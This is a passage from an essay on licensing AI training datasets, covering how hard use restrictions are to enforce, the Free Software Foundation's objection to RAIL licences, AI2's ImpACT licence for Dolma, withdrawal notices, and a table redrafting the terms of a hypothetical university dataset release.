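Detecting breaches remains an unsolved problem. Programs can scan public code for uses of a licensed model, but they are much worse at determining the purpose of each use. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking" and expect academics and small organisations to struggle most. They would like a place where the public can report violations.

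The open-source movement objects to such licences on principle because it holds that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, which rules out bans on commercial or harmful use. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the foundation's licensing manager argued that these licences can give the developer power over users without giving users what they need to control the software, such as its source code and training data. Some critics would accept the licences under another name, such as "responsible source".

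The Foundation's own licences also impose conditions, but on sharing the code rather than using it. Its argument is about software, and users don't need a list of questions and answers to control their computers. For datasets, the more practical objection is that bans accumulate. A developer who trains on three hundred datasets might have to pass on three hundred lists of forbidden uses, some of which will conflict.

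*Dolma* (2023) presents its corpus as a "medium risk" release under AI2's own ImpACT licence. The licence required users to publish a short report on anything they built from the data and distributed, including trained models. It was also unusually specific about the consequences of a breach. According to AI2, anyone who broke the use restrictions and didn't put it right within 30 days could lose the licence, and AI2 could name them publicly. A university could also name violators publicly without going to court.

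Eight months later, AI2 stopped using the licence for Dolma. In its announcement, AI2 cited researchers' needs and mentioned no violations. The change also let it release its OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under the permissive Apache licence. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence. These reversals suggest that developers often decide that protection they can't measure isn't worth the friction, though the reversals don't show that the bans failed to prevent harm.

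### Looking after the terms

Whatever terms a dataset's maker chooses, users need to be able to find them. Microsoft could have included the full licence for MS-Celeb-1M in the download, so that anyone who copied the whole folder would also have copied the terms. Code and data also need separate licence labels. Mahari and colleagues found that Hugging Face showed too permissive a licence for 27% of the datasets they checked, often because contributors had mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

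*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for advice from language models, is a good example of basic upkeep. The dataset has a version number and a DOI (a permanent identifier that still works if the files move), and its maintenance log cites the versions of the model companies' terms that its makers relied on. They also state plainly that commercial use is allowed.

A restriction that tells users to ask permission should list an office or a shared address as the contact, because the restriction becomes a complete ban once nobody answers. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* warns that a dataset can become inaccessible when the researchers who managed it leave, for instance after defending a thesis.

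Makers should also plan for withdrawal. *An Ethical Highlighter* examined 14 datasets of people, chosen because they were popular or controversial, and the makers of 11 had taken them down. Users learn nothing from a page that just returns an error, as DukeMTMC's did. AI2's notice about Dolma is a better example, even though it loosened the terms. It covers the date, the reason, and what people who had already downloaded the data or built something from it needed to do. A withdrawal notice should cover the same points, starting with whether users should delete their copies and stop using models trained on them. It should stay at the dataset's old address, with the original terms attached.

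### The invented release, redrafted

Dataset releases often combine enforceable terms with requests. *DigitalCoach* (2026) presents a dataset of people learning to use software and describes plans to release redacted transcripts under a research-use licence, with extra terms on riskier material such as screen recordings. It also states that the dataset "is not intended for" systems that profile or evaluate individual participants, but this is only a request unless the licence repeats it.

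The university team could have sorted its own terms before releasing anything. Suppose it wants to limit the data to research because it hopes to charge companies for other uses, and the university is willing to run a sign-up page. For each term, the team has to name who could act on a breach, how they would find out about it, and what remedy they could get.

| Line in the new release | Who could act | How they would learn of a breach | What they could obtain | Decision |
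|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You will use the questions and answers, and models trained on them, only for research." | The university, against whoever signed | Planted markers, product documentation or a tip | An end to access; perhaps the unpaid fee | Keep, in a signed agreement |
| "You may publish such models for research use only, with this limit attached." | The university, against whoever signed | Model pages that name the dataset; markers | A corrected label; little from people who already have the model | Keep, in the agreement |
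| "You will not repost the questions and answers." | The university, against whoever signed | Searches of hosting sites; a different code in each copy | An end to access; removal, if the host cooperates | Keep, in the agreement |
| "Each quoted paragraph keeps its paper's licence, shown beside it." | The paper's author or publisher | Public copies, or a product's answers | Removal, and sometimes damages | Keep, on the page and in the files |
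| "We will remove a paragraph within 30 days if we had no right to include it." | The author, against the university | The next version and its log | Removal, or a complaint to the university | Keep, as the team's promise |
| "You will not use the data for surveillance or weapons." | The university, in theory | No realistic way | Nothing | Delete |
| "Please check an answer against the paper before relying on it." | Nobody | No way | Nothing | Label as a request |
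| "Please tell us what you build." | Nobody | No way | Nothing | Label as a request |

The team removes the sentence "for research purposes only" from the paper and instead tells readers that they must sign an agreement and where to find it. The team also replaces the remark in its ethics statement that others might misuse the data with information a user can act on, namely how many of the model's answers team members checked and how many were wrong.

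The team must also remove the general CC BY tag, because it would permit everything the agreement forbids. The team leaves out paragraphs from papers under arXiv's own licence and links to those papers instead. Paragraphs from CC BY papers stay under CC BY, and the agreement states that none of its limits apply to them, because the team has no right to restrict their use.

A court in New York might still hold that copyright law preempts the first line, and the markers would work poorly on a product that gives out only text. But the engineer would have signed that line on the company's behalf, and the company's lawyer might well have stopped the project at that point.

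If nobody at the university will run the sign-up page, the first three lines can't be enforced either, because nobody will have agreed to them. The team should delete them, put its own questions and answers under CC BY, and add one more request: "We made this dataset for research. Please write to us before you use it in a product." The engineer could ignore this request but would know exactly what was allowed. This is probably the better release for questions that any company could generate from the same public papers.
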